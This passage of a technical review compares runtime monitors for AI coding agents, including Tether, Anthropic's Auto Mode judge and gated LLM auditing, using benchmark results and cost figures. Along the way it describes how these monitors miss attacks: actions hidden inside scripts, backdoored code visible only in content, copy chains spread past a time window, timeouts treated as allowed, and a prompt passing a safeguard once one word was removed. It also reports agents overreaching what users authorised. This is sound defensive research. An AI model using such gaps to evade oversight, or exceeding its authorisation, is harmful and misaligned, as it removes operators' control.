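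Tether, a formal monitor built at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, gets around this by running the command in isolation and checking what it did. Auto Mode, an LLM judge in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reads the command and decides whether the user would want it. Tether's developers replayed the same recorded runs through both.

### Running a command before allowing it

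*Tether* sets out these steps for each command the agent proposes:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read existing files, but any changes go to a scratch directory.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds back its network requests.
3. Tether translates these records into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
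4. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them.

Discarding a command's file changes can't undo its network requests. The proxy forwards each request once the policy has allowed everything up to that point, so if a command makes an acceptable request and then breaks a rule, the request has already gone out by the time the file changes are discarded.

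Tether reads system calls, as the Unix monitors of the 1990s did, but it uses them to work out where data went rather than to compare them with those from normal runs. System calls can show that a script read `a.txt` and then wrote `b.txt`, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Tether treats it as if it does, which causes some false alarms but avoids missing leaks.

The machine-checked proofs of Tether's policy cover only abstract actions, so they apply to a real command only if it is correctly translated into those actions. The developers tested the translation on randomly generated chains of file operations with known answers. They also had an adversarial agent try to get past the system, and fixed the gaps it found until no attempt within Tether's scope succeeded.

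### Labels that follow the data

Tether gives every file a confidentiality label, which from lowest to highest is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. A second label records whether the content is trusted. Write σ(f) for the confidentiality label of file f. When the agent copies file s to file d, the label goes with the content:

σ(d) = σ(s)

If a command combines several files, the result takes the highest of their labels. In the simplest version of the policy, the agent may upload s only if σ(s) is Public.

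In an example from *Tether*, a company's server inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The user wants to keep the inventory from reaching GitHub, an outside site for sharing code, but is happy for the agent to upload reports there. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to GitHub | Public | allowed | Public |
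| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | denied | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that checks each command separately must treat them alike, either letting the inventory leak or blocking an ordinary report. Tether can distinguish them because the copy changed the report's label.

If the agent instead copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the temporary file becomes Sensitive at the first copy and the report at the second, so the same rule denies the upload. This works for any number of copies. If σ(f₀) is Sensitive and each file in the chain f₁, f₂, …, fₖ is a copy of the one before, each file gets its predecessor's label, so σ(fₖ), the only label the upload rule checks, is also Sensitive.

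A monitor that keeps a log of events but no labels has to reconstruct the chain. *Tether* gives the example of Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about past events. One Dogwood rule can cover an upload after one copy, but two copies need a second rule that connects them through the intermediate file. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

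patterns. With three kinds and up to four copies, that makes 120. Like an outcome rule, the single label rule covers all of them and every longer chain.

A single Dogwood rule could also cover chains of any length by forbidding the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. But that rule would block the upload of a status file copied from a public template, which Tether allows.

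Labels lose much of this precision once the data enters the agent's context, the text the model reads. Tether labels the context separately and raises that label to Sensitive when a command prints a Sensitive file. From then on, the agent could include the inventory, even paraphrased, in anything it writes. The full policy therefore checks the higher of the context's label and the file's label before an upload.

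That policy never lowers the context's label once it has been raised, so an agent that has read the inventory for a local check can't upload even a public report to GitHub for the rest of the run. This makes the policy as strict as Schneider's two-state automaton for outside hosts.

### A language model in place of the user's approval

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accept 93% of these requests, and those who get many stop paying close attention. Auto Mode leaves the decision to a language model.

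File reads skip this judge because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because a person can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it blocks, the model considers the same input again with written reasoning, and the second verdict counts. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false-positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the full process.

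The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results or the agent's explanations. This partly answers the objection that a judge reads the attacker's text, since planted instructions usually arrive in a tool result. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the judge doesn't see the file, but it does see the agent about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and that is enough reason to block the call.

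The judge can't check provenance. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the judge can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. It couldn't apply the payee rule from the banking example either, because the known payees appear only in tool results, which the judge doesn't see.

Anthropic tested the judge in March on two sets of dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a study with paid testers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, present the first independent evaluation. The miss rates differ greatly between the tests:

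| Dangerous actions | Missed by Auto Mode |
|---|---|
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 17% of 52 |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 |
| Actions after ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 |

The 52 real actions came from sessions in which Claude did more than the user had asked. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

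In the study with paid testers, a dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary requests. The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A judge that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so Auto Mode's block rate is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, which Anthropic doesn't report for this study.

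Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provides better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic used one set of these attacks to improve the judge, and Apollo then tested the judge on a second set that Anthropic never saw. After the changes, the judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

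A separate test of prompt injection is less informative because attacks rarely succeeded even without the judge. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with Auto Mode on, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%.

Ji and colleagues chose requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits aren't, so the 81% measures how the judge handles unclear permission rather than how often it misses attacks in general. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 of those got through. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 were in categories the judge doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the judge missed 70.3% of those the user hadn't authorised and blocked 31.9% of the others.

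These rates are per action. If a run has 25 tool calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the run has a 9.5% chance of at least one. The comparison with Tether counts whole runs, so Auto Mode's false-positive rates there would be higher than 0.4% even if the judge were equally accurate on each action.

### The results on each benchmark

In the attacked runs of both benchmarks, the agent had an ordinary task and a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, with 88 ordinary tasks and four side tasks. LinuxArena covers software work on ten simulated production systems, with over 340 ordinary tasks and 81 side tasks.

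Tether used the same 24 rules throughout. For each task, its developers set the labels, protected files and permitted hosts according to the description of the ordinary task. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and settings added.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
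| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

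Across both benchmarks, Tether flagged all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). By default, Auto Mode flagged 91.6% of attacks and 9.7% of harmless runs. With the policy, those rates fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. Auto Mode can also give different verdicts on the same run.

On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether had much higher recall and far fewer false alarms than the judge. On LinuxArena, the judge with the policy missed two of the 145 attacks but flagged 46 fewer harmless runs than Tether. The two misses are weak evidence of lower recall, because a monitor with the judge's 1.4% miss rate would catch all 145 attacks about 13% of the time by chance.

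The judge's overall false-positive rate is lower than Tether's because 86% of the harmless runs come from LinuxArena. If both benchmarks counted equally, the rate would be 3.7% for Tether and 8.2% for the judge with the policy.

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, for instance while installing software. In seven, it had contacted a host that wasn't on the task's list. The other 17 involved secret or sensitive files, which an agent can open by accident when it searches every file on the system.

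Tether's developers consider the first two groups correct denials, since nobody had requested those actions. On that view, only 17 of the 1,590 harmless runs (1.1%) produced real errors. But a user whose software fails to install would probably still call the denial a false alarm. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to most of the default Auto Mode's false alarms, which blocked edits that the task had explicitly allowed.

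### How the test favoured Tether

Tether's developers built the engine, wrote the policy and selected the runs. To refine the policy, they had a language model propose rules and tested these on benchmark traces until the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs. *Tether* reports no separate set of traces for the final test, so both the 100% recall and the 4.7% false-positive rate may be optimistic. However, the developers did not use the side tasks when they set the labels for each task.

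Tether's developers gave the judge the same policy, but in an unsuitable form. According to Anthropic's documentation, operators should write Auto Mode's rules in ordinary prose, but the developers used Tether's notation with a brief explanation. They also put the policy in the field for soft rules, which a specific user request or a listed exception can override. A fairer test would have put the list of permitted hosts in Auto Mode's hard rules, which no user request can override, because the judge with the policy missed attacks by allowing some requests to hosts not on the list.

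The tested judge was an open-source implementation of Auto Mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's product.

Tether's biggest advantage was that it had data on what each command had done, while the judge had to infer this from the text. The test therefore can't show whether formal rules or a language model would reach better verdicts from the same facts. Giving the judge Tether's list of abstract actions would help answer this. Warrender and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model for Unix monitors, and the same may be true here.

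### The runs outside the test

Tether's developers excluded runs that needed outside services they couldn't simulate and runs they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which Tether could trace and model every action. The test used about 36% of the 550 attacks and 40% of the 550 harmless runs in the published MonitoringBenchHonest collection.

The developers then looked at the other runs they could replay. They estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a language model to read their content. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, where Tether can't follow the data. Tether can stop these runs only by banning both entirely.

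*Tether* gives no counts for these percentages, and the wording leaves their denominators unclear. It also doesn't specify whether they cover attacks, harmless runs or both. Three readings are possible:

- The denominator is the replayable runs outside the main test, which is the most literal reading. The two categories then cover 64.5% of those runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 93.6% on LinuxArena, with no explanation for the rest.
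- The denominator is all replayable runs. The remaining 35.5% and 6.4% would then be the runs in the main test.
- The second pair of percentages applies only to runs that don't need content inspection. The ban would then stop 26.1% and 55.7% of the larger group.

The second reading would greatly change how to interpret the 100% recall. If the percentages also describe attacks, Tether could follow the data in only about 36% of attacks on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% on LinuxArena. Even with the ban, it would stop at most 72% of attacks on the first and 78% on the second.

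The ban would also block legitimate work, since programmers routinely use databases and background processes. The 4.7% false-positive rate doesn't include these blocks, and *Tether* reports no rate for the stricter policy.

### Attacks that each monitor missed

With or without the policy, Auto Mode missed attacks carried out inside scripts, because the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script does. Tether can catch such an attack if the script's system calls break a rule. The judge was also inconsistent about permitted hosts, even though it had both the host's name and the list. A few lines of code can check a host against the list the same way every time.

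Tether can't catch attacks that are visible only in content. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website's login page. An honest agent and a hostile one would both read the page's code and write a corrected version, but the hostile agent's version would also let an attacker log in. Both runs consist of the same abstract actions on the same file, with the same labels. By Ferrando's condition on abstractions, no monitor that reads only those actions can classify both runs correctly. Tracing more system calls wouldn't help, because the runs differ only in what the new code does.

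A language model that reads the code might notice the difference. But Auto Mode normally leaves edits inside the project to later review, so a judge would have to inspect those edits as well. The comparison provides no evidence of how many such attacks a judge would catch, because its 344 attacks exclude those visible only in content.

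## Rules that choose what a language model inspects

A language model can read the content that Tether's rules can't interpret, but reading every action takes many tokens. A monitor can save most of them by using cheap rules to pick the actions worth reading. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built and tested a monitor of this kind. (Eugene Zhang, the first author, is not the Ruiyang Zhang who wrote *Why Formal Monitors Fail*.)

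The monitor checks the agent's next action against the rules. If a rule matches, the monitor holds the action while an LLM judge reads it together with the task description and the agent's recent records. Otherwise, the action runs without further inspection.

Some gate rules match a single event, such as a shell command that contains a certain text pattern. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and a later attempt to send something out. Schneider's two-state automaton checks for nearly the same sequence, but it blocks the action instead of triggering an inspection.

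A gate rule can be broader than a blocking rule, because a false alarm adds only one call to the judge instead of stopping legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues' rule that flags any transfer is a poor blocking rule, since it flagged 44% of harmless banking runs. It would be a better gate than the payee rule, however, because it also flagged more attacks. The argument about diverse attacks still applies to the gate, since the judge never inspects an attack that no rule matches.

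### Five rounds of tuning

The judge labels each action it reads as benign, suspicious or malicious. The monitor flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

A language model, the optimizer, writes both the gate rules and the judge's prompt. It starts from a generic prompt and a single rule that selects every action able to change something or send information out. In each round, it reads the current version, statistics on how often each rule matched, and examples of missed unsafe runs and false alarms. It then proposes new rules and a new prompt, which replace the old ones only if they increase

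J = recall − false-positive rate − λ · C/C₀

C is the average number of tokens the judge uses per run, and C₀ is that average for the starting version. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so halving the tokens adds 0.05 to J, as much as catching two more of the 40 unsafe runs in the tuning data.

| Round | Unsafe runs flagged (of 40) | Harmless runs flagged (of 40) | Inspections per run | Tokens per run | J |
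|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 | 2 | 6.69 | 34.3k | 0.325 |
| 1 | 23 | 2 | 5.05 | 32.6k | 0.430 |
| 2 | 28 | 3 | 4.85 | 33.7k | 0.527 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 | 3.81 | 26.8k | 0.722 |
| 4 | 37 | 3 | 2.94 | 19.2k | 0.794 |
| 5 | 38 | 3 | 2.52 | 15.7k | 0.829 |

For the last round, J is 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.829.

The first round added four detections of unsafe runs and used slightly fewer tokens. The second used more tokens and added a false alarm, but its five additional detections outweighed both. The third improved results the most, adding seven detections and using a fifth fewer tokens. The last two rounds mainly reduced token use, by another 41%, and added three detections.

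Over all five rounds, J rose by 0.504. Higher recall added 0.475, lower token use added 0.054, and the extra false alarm subtracted 0.025.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the rules or only the prompt. The starting rule was broad, so most harmful actions probably reached the judge from the beginning. Much of the gain in recall may therefore come from the better prompt.

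### The test on new tasks

The runs come from *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark of more than 350 workplace tasks in which agents use a real terminal, browser, file system and chat program. Some harm results from malicious requests and some from carelessness, so recall here is the share of unsafe runs that a monitor flags, whether or not anyone attacked the agent.

Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs of four older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They kept only runs that a program and a language model had both labeled safe, or had both labeled unsafe with the harm completed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases that a monitor in real use would have to decide. The final test used 149 runs of 72 tasks not used for tuning.

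| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Inspections per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47.8k |
| Untuned gate and judge | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34.0k |
| Tuned gate and judge | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14.6k |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69%. Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated monitor missed, which implies that the gated monitor caught three that full auditing missed. If the two had equal recall, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time, so it is somewhat uncertain whether gating lowers recall.

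In five of the ten runs, the gate let the decisive action through. These actions were a software upgrade, a Python call missing from the gate's keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks. The benchmark records a click by the page element's number, not the button's text, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked.

In the other five, the judge read the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run. A perfect gate would therefore have recovered at most five of the ten.

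The monitor's counting rule also favors full auditing, because each extra inspection is another chance to reach three suspicious verdicts. If only a malicious verdict counted, full auditing would flag 61.7% of unsafe runs and the gated monitor 63.0%, so the advantage of full auditing comes largely from adding up suspicious verdicts.

Both recall figures also include refusals, which Zhang and colleagues counted as alarms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, and its provider's safeguards rejected 15 of the gated monitor's 347 requests, apparently because of harmful content in the traces. Fourteen of the gated monitor's 59 detections depend on these refusals alone, and without them its recall could be as low as 55.6%. The corresponding figure for full auditing is 64.2%. In one case, the safeguards rejected a request because the task asked for screenshots taken "silently", and accepted it once that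 word was removed. Treating refusals as alarms is cautious, but it will also block some legitimate tasks because of their wording.

### False alarms in small samples

On a separate validation set, the same tuned monitor flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), compared with the 5.9% false-positive rate that looked like an improvement on full auditing. Unfamiliar tasks don't explain the difference, because 32 of the 51 validation tasks also appeared in the tuning data, where other models ran them.

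On the validation set, the rule about three suspicious verdicts added two detections and caused five of the eight false alarms. Zhang and colleagues explain that some harmless runs in that set repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. On the test set, the rule added eight detections and one false alarm.

With 33 runs, a rate of 24.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 42%. For the 4 of 68 in the test, the range is about 2% to 14%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two sets only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they aren't, because several models attempted the same tasks and one awkward task can cause several false alarms.

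The two sets together have 12 false alarms in 101 runs, or 11.9%, which is almost exactly the rate of full auditing on the test set, so the data don't establish that the gate reduces false alarms. Measuring a rate near 6% to within two percentage points would take about 540 independent harmless runs, preferably from many tasks.

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) account for sample size when they choose thresholds. In their monitor, a small classifier scores each input using the monitored model's internal activations. A second small classifier predicts how much a larger model would improve that score, and the monitor calls the larger model only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. They select this threshold using statistical tests on separate data, so that with 90% confidence the share of calls stays within a budget. The same method can instead limit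 the error rate.

Such a test would not establish that the gated monitor's false-positive rate is below 10%. A monitor with a true rate of 10% would still raise four or fewer false alarms in 68 harmless runs about 18% of the time.

The predicted benefit is also a better guide than the first classifier's uncertainty. In one example, a user asks how to damage someone's car, and the first classifier confidently rates the exchange as harmless. A monitor that sends only uncertain cases to the larger model would skip this one, but the second classifier predicts that the larger model will do better. When the larger model could inspect up to 35% of inputs, choosing them by predicted benefit was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by uncertainty. Pona and colleagues tested single prompts and conversations. The guarantee depends on future inputs resembling the calibration data, and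 an attacker may send inputs that do not.

### Series and parallel

A gate followed by a judge combines two monitors in series, so an alarm requires both. In a parallel combination, either monitor can raise the alarm alone.

Suppose a gate passes 80 of 100 attacks to the judge, and the judge flags 62 of those 80. Recall in series is

(80/100) × (62/80) = 62%

The combined recall of the gate and the judge is the gate's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the attacks that the gate passes to it, which may differ from the judge's recall on all attacks. Since the judge's recall can't exceed 1, the combination can't have higher recall than the gate. The combined false-positive rate is a product of the same form, so it can't exceed the gate's either.

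When the two monitors run in parallel, their combined recall is the sum of their recalls minus the share of attacks that both flag, because the sum counts those attacks twice. Their false-positive rates combine in the same way.

If we only know how each monitor performs alone, we have to guess how often both flag the same run. The usual guess is independence, meaning that one monitor flagging an attack doesn't change the chance that the other does. Suppose the judge alone would flag 70 of the 100 attacks, the gate flags 20% of harmless runs, and the judge flags 10% of them.

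| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 80% | 20% |
| Judge alone | 70% | 10% |
| In series, if independent | 56% | 2% |
| In parallel, if independent | 94% | 28% |

The gate's ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 4 and the judge's is 7, so running them in series gives a ratio of 28, the product of the two. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive this multiplication rule for pairs of models that score simulated attacks. They warn that two stages are no better than one when their errors correlate.

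Errors usually correlate because some attacks are harder for every monitor. Suppose half of the 100 attacks are obvious and both monitors flag all of them. Of the 50 disguised attacks, the gate flags 60% and the judge 40%, which keeps their overall recall at 80% and 70%. Even if the monitors are independent on the disguised attacks, both flag 0.6 × 0.4 × 50 = 12 of them, plus the 50 obvious ones. Recall is then 62% in series and 80 + 70 − 62 = 88% in parallel, compared with 56% and 94% if the monitors were independent on all attacks.

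The overlap moves both results by six points, in opposite directions. Veterinary researchers apply this correction, called covariance, when they combine blood and fecal tests for a disease of sheep, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*. An operator who knows only the two recalls can conclude that the combined recall lies between 50% and 70% in series and between 80% and 100% in parallel.

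*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a bowel cancer test that doctors gave twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the results were independent, two tests would be expected to detect 99% of cancers at least once. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the two together still detected nine of ten. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the results for the 1,299 patients without cancer show the same pattern. About 245 of them would be expected to test positive at least once if the results were independent, but only 177 did.

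Anthropic's study with paid testers measured the overlap between two monitors of an agent, Auto Mode and the testers. The testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that Auto Mode allowed. They would have been expected to block about 16 if the two monitors were independent. Using both in parallel would have raised recall only from 89.0%, with Auto Mode alone, to 89.6%.

Auto Mode's two stages run in series. On the 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, Anthropic reports that the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, so the second stage confirmed about 89% of the correct alarms it received. On ordinary traffic, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, confirming only about 5% of the false alarms. Its written reasoning removed most of them even though both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, which one would expect to make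 their errors correlate strongly. The warning from Noumi and colleagues therefore seems too broad for this case.

A second stage cannot recover attacks that the first stage discards. *Escalate or Close* measured this effect on web requests, using low-compute first stages that passed the top fifth of traffic to Jev, the language model without attack examples. Jev escalated 99% of path traversal attacks on its own. It escalated 19% when the first stage counted short text sequences and had not trained on such attacks, and 79% when the first stage was ModernBERT.

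Fixed rules did better as the first stage, escalating at least 89% of every attack family that the learned classifiers had not seen in training. But on a set of recent exploits, the same combination of rules and Jev escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It escalated 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them the same score as ordinary requests. A gate therefore needs a separate test on each attack family, as a trained classifier does.

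### Several monitors on one agent

A monitor is best paired with one that misses different attacks, which is more likely when the two receive different inputs. In Anthropic's Auto Mode, for instance, a probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent. Auto Mode's separate judge doesn't receive tool results, so it never sees an injection worded to evade the probe.

Ferrando built AgenticRV, a system that runs different kinds of monitors on the same agent, and tested it on a scripted agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal-logic monitor required recent approval before a repair and rejected any report labeled as containing secrets. A second monitor checked where each report was going and searched its text for a secret key. Each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests.

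If the monitors' misses were independent, each monitor would be expected to catch two thirds of the other's misses. Here each caught all of them, because one used the history and the other used the content. Ferrando constructed the cases to demonstrate the benefit of complementary monitors, so they don't provide an estimate of how large it would be in practice.

Sharing an agent in this way requires each monitor to observe enough to decide its own property. For example, a rule might let an agent send a report about an incident only after someone has approved a report on that incident. If a manager has approved only a report on incident A, the monitor should permit the agent's report on A and reject a report on B.

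If the monitor's input leaves out the incident, both runs become "approval, report", which violates Ferrando's condition on abstractions. He also proves the converse, that a correct monitor exists whenever the condition holds. A designer could in principle list every possible observation with its answer, and a monitor that follows the list would never be wrong. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build such a monitor.

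He tested this rule with eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe:

| What the approval monitor observes | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and requests, by incident | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals and requests, without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| Requests only | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the monitor's input never includes an approval, so the monitor blocks everything. Rejecting unclear actions prevents harm, but the monitor still can't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. The browser clicks in the OpenAgentSafety runs also lack necessary information, since "click element 17" might mean saving a draft or deleting a project.

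Filtering out events that seem irrelevant can also cause errors. Suppose an approval is valid for six steps, and the agent attempts a repair seven steps after receiving it. If three of the steps in between were diagnostic checks and the designer filtered them out, the monitor counts only four steps and accepts the expired approval.

The monitors' verdicts also need a common form. In the incident example, one monitor returns "satisfied" or "violation", and the other returns "ok", "unsafe destination" or "secret content". AgenticRV translates all of these into permit, reject, inconclusive or error, and a single policy then determines the action taken. An operator can replace one monitor with another without changing any decision, provided the translated responses stay the same, including any timeouts.

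The translation can lose information. A "suspicious" verdict from the judge of Zhang and colleagues is neither a permission nor a rejection, and three such verdicts carry more weight than two. The judge's monitor would have to count these verdicts itself and return "reject" at the third. In Ferrando's tests, one rejection was enough to block an action. With this parallel combination, each additional monitor can add false alarms.

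AgenticRV can block only the actions it can hold, such as a call to a tool it wraps or an outgoing message to another agent. It can observe the other agent's progress reports, but it can't stop what that agent does on its own computer.

Holding each action separately may not be enough if the agent acts in parallel. If the daily limit is $1,000 and nothing has been spent, two simultaneous payments of $600 to the same recipient would each pass the check. The monitor has to finish checking and releasing one payment before it checks the next.

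## Running cost and false alarms when attacks are rare

A monitor that checks each action before allowing it delays the agent. Running the monitor also costs money, though the computing cost is tiny for simple rules and can be considerable for an LLM judge. Someone also has to review the alarms, and when attacks are rare, reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the monitor.

### Work and memory per event

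A finite-state monitor needs the least computation. At each event it looks up one table entry, stores the new state and discards the event, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of events.

The payee rule's set of known accounts grows with the records, but the time to check whether a payee is in it stays about the same. A million 34-character account numbers take up about 34 megabytes, so the growth hardly matters for this rule.

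How a monitor stores past events matters more when a rule connects several of them. To enforce a rule against uploading a copy of a copy of a sensitive file, a monitor that keeps only a log has to find two earlier copy operations linked by an intermediate file. A log with 1,000 copy operations contains 499,500 pairs, although a good index lets the monitor skip most of them. Tether instead keeps one set of labels per file, so its memory grows with the number of files rather than the number of copy operations.

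A time limit can keep storage small, because the monitor can discard older events. One rule by Kekatos and colleagues counts events in a sliding window of six time units, and the monitor needs only the events in that window. But a time limit can also cause the monitor to miss an attack whose steps are too far apart. According to *Tether*, Amazon's Dogwood looks back at most 24 hours by default. With that limit, an agent could copy a sensitive file on Monday and upload the copy on Wednesday without triggering a rule against that sequence.

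The rule also limits which programs can check it. DejaVu, an alternative to MonPoly that stores values in a compressed form, raised the same 347 alarms on the STAC chains, so an operator could use whichever is faster for those rules. But the basic version of DejaVu doesn't support time windows. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes rules for simulated medical evacuations that MonPoly could check in full, while basic DejaVu could check only the parts without time limits.

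A Markov monitor either calculates a probability at each step or looks up one that it calculated in advance. An LLM judge may have to read the whole context again. Suppose a run has 25 tool calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the trace. A judge that rereads the trace at every call reads

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 25,000 = 325,000 tokens

which is 13 times the length of the finished trace. With 50 calls the total is 1,275,000, almost four times as much. Storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed avoids much of the repeated computation, and a gate reduces the number of readings.

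### Measured times

Few studies of agent monitors report how long a check takes, and those that do measure different things.

| Monitor | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two simple rules | one whole trace | median 7 µs |
| ProbGuard, household agent | one decision, stored forecasts, up to 32 states | under 50 ms |
| ProbGuard, household agent | one decision, forecast calculated afresh | 430 ms on average |
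| ProbGuard, driving | one check | 101 ms on average |
| Tether | one command, run in isolation and traced | no figure reported |

The first row comes from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), which timed a monitor on 4,080 traces. The monitor stops the agent after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. In 95% of traces, the check took at most 31 microseconds. The agent's language model took a median of 3.6 seconds per trace, about half a million times the monitor's median.

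This monitor looks for mistakes rather than attacks, and it wasn't good at finding them. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, it stopped GPT-4o-mini 186 times. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. The monitor's speed shows that simple rules take almost no time to run, but it doesn't show that they are worth running.

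ProbGuard's running times depend heavily on the implementation. Mapping an observation to a state took 0.07 milliseconds, and calculating the forecast took nearly all of the rest. With stored forecasts, Wang and colleagues measured 5 to 8 milliseconds for small chains, 13 for eight states and 28 for sixteen. Looking up a forecast in such a small table should take far less than a millisecond and hardly depend on the number of states, so most of this time probably comes from the surrounding software, and a better implementation might be much faster.

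For driving, Wang and colleagues suggest running the check every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so that it takes 10% to 20% of the interval. This reduces computation but can delay a warning by up to a second, and at the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second in advance.

Tether has to trace a command's system calls, and a complex command can make thousands of them. Listing one directory can produce hundreds of abstract actions, so Tether combines those that only read standard system folders. Its developers report that the tracing program slowed their experiments and suggest a faster tracer and a compiled version of the policy engine.

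A slow monitor can also be less safe. When Tether timed out in the replays, its developers counted the run as allowed. This did not affect the reported recall, because only one attack timed out, and Tether had already blocked it. In real use, an attacker might deliberately write commands that take too long to trace.

We can't rank the methods by the times in the table. One time covers a whole trace and the others a single step, and the researchers used different software and tasks. Gurram's monitor also reads records that the agent has already produced, whereas Tether has to create its own. A fair comparison would run every monitor on the same traces and machine, and include the time spent collecting each monitor's input.

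A monitor can also save computation by ending bad runs early. Wang and colleagues report that token use fell by an average of 12.05% in their comparison with AgentSpec, a system that checks written rules after each action. But halting harmless runs also saves tokens, so part of this reduction may come from false alarms.

### Costs outside the running monitor

Tether's policy has only 24 rules, but it also needs long lists of protected paths and permitted hosts, and separate settings for each task. Its developers refined the policy over several rounds. They compare this work with SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, whose practical policies took the security community about five years to develop. The translation from system calls also took several attempts. An adversarial agent succeeded in 40% of its attacks on an early version and in none of its attacks on the third.

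Wang and colleagues wrote about 200 lines of Python to describe household states and 250 to describe driving. At 30 training runs per task, an operator with 100 household tasks would need 3,000 runs. Getting the statistical guarantee would take at least 53,000 runs.

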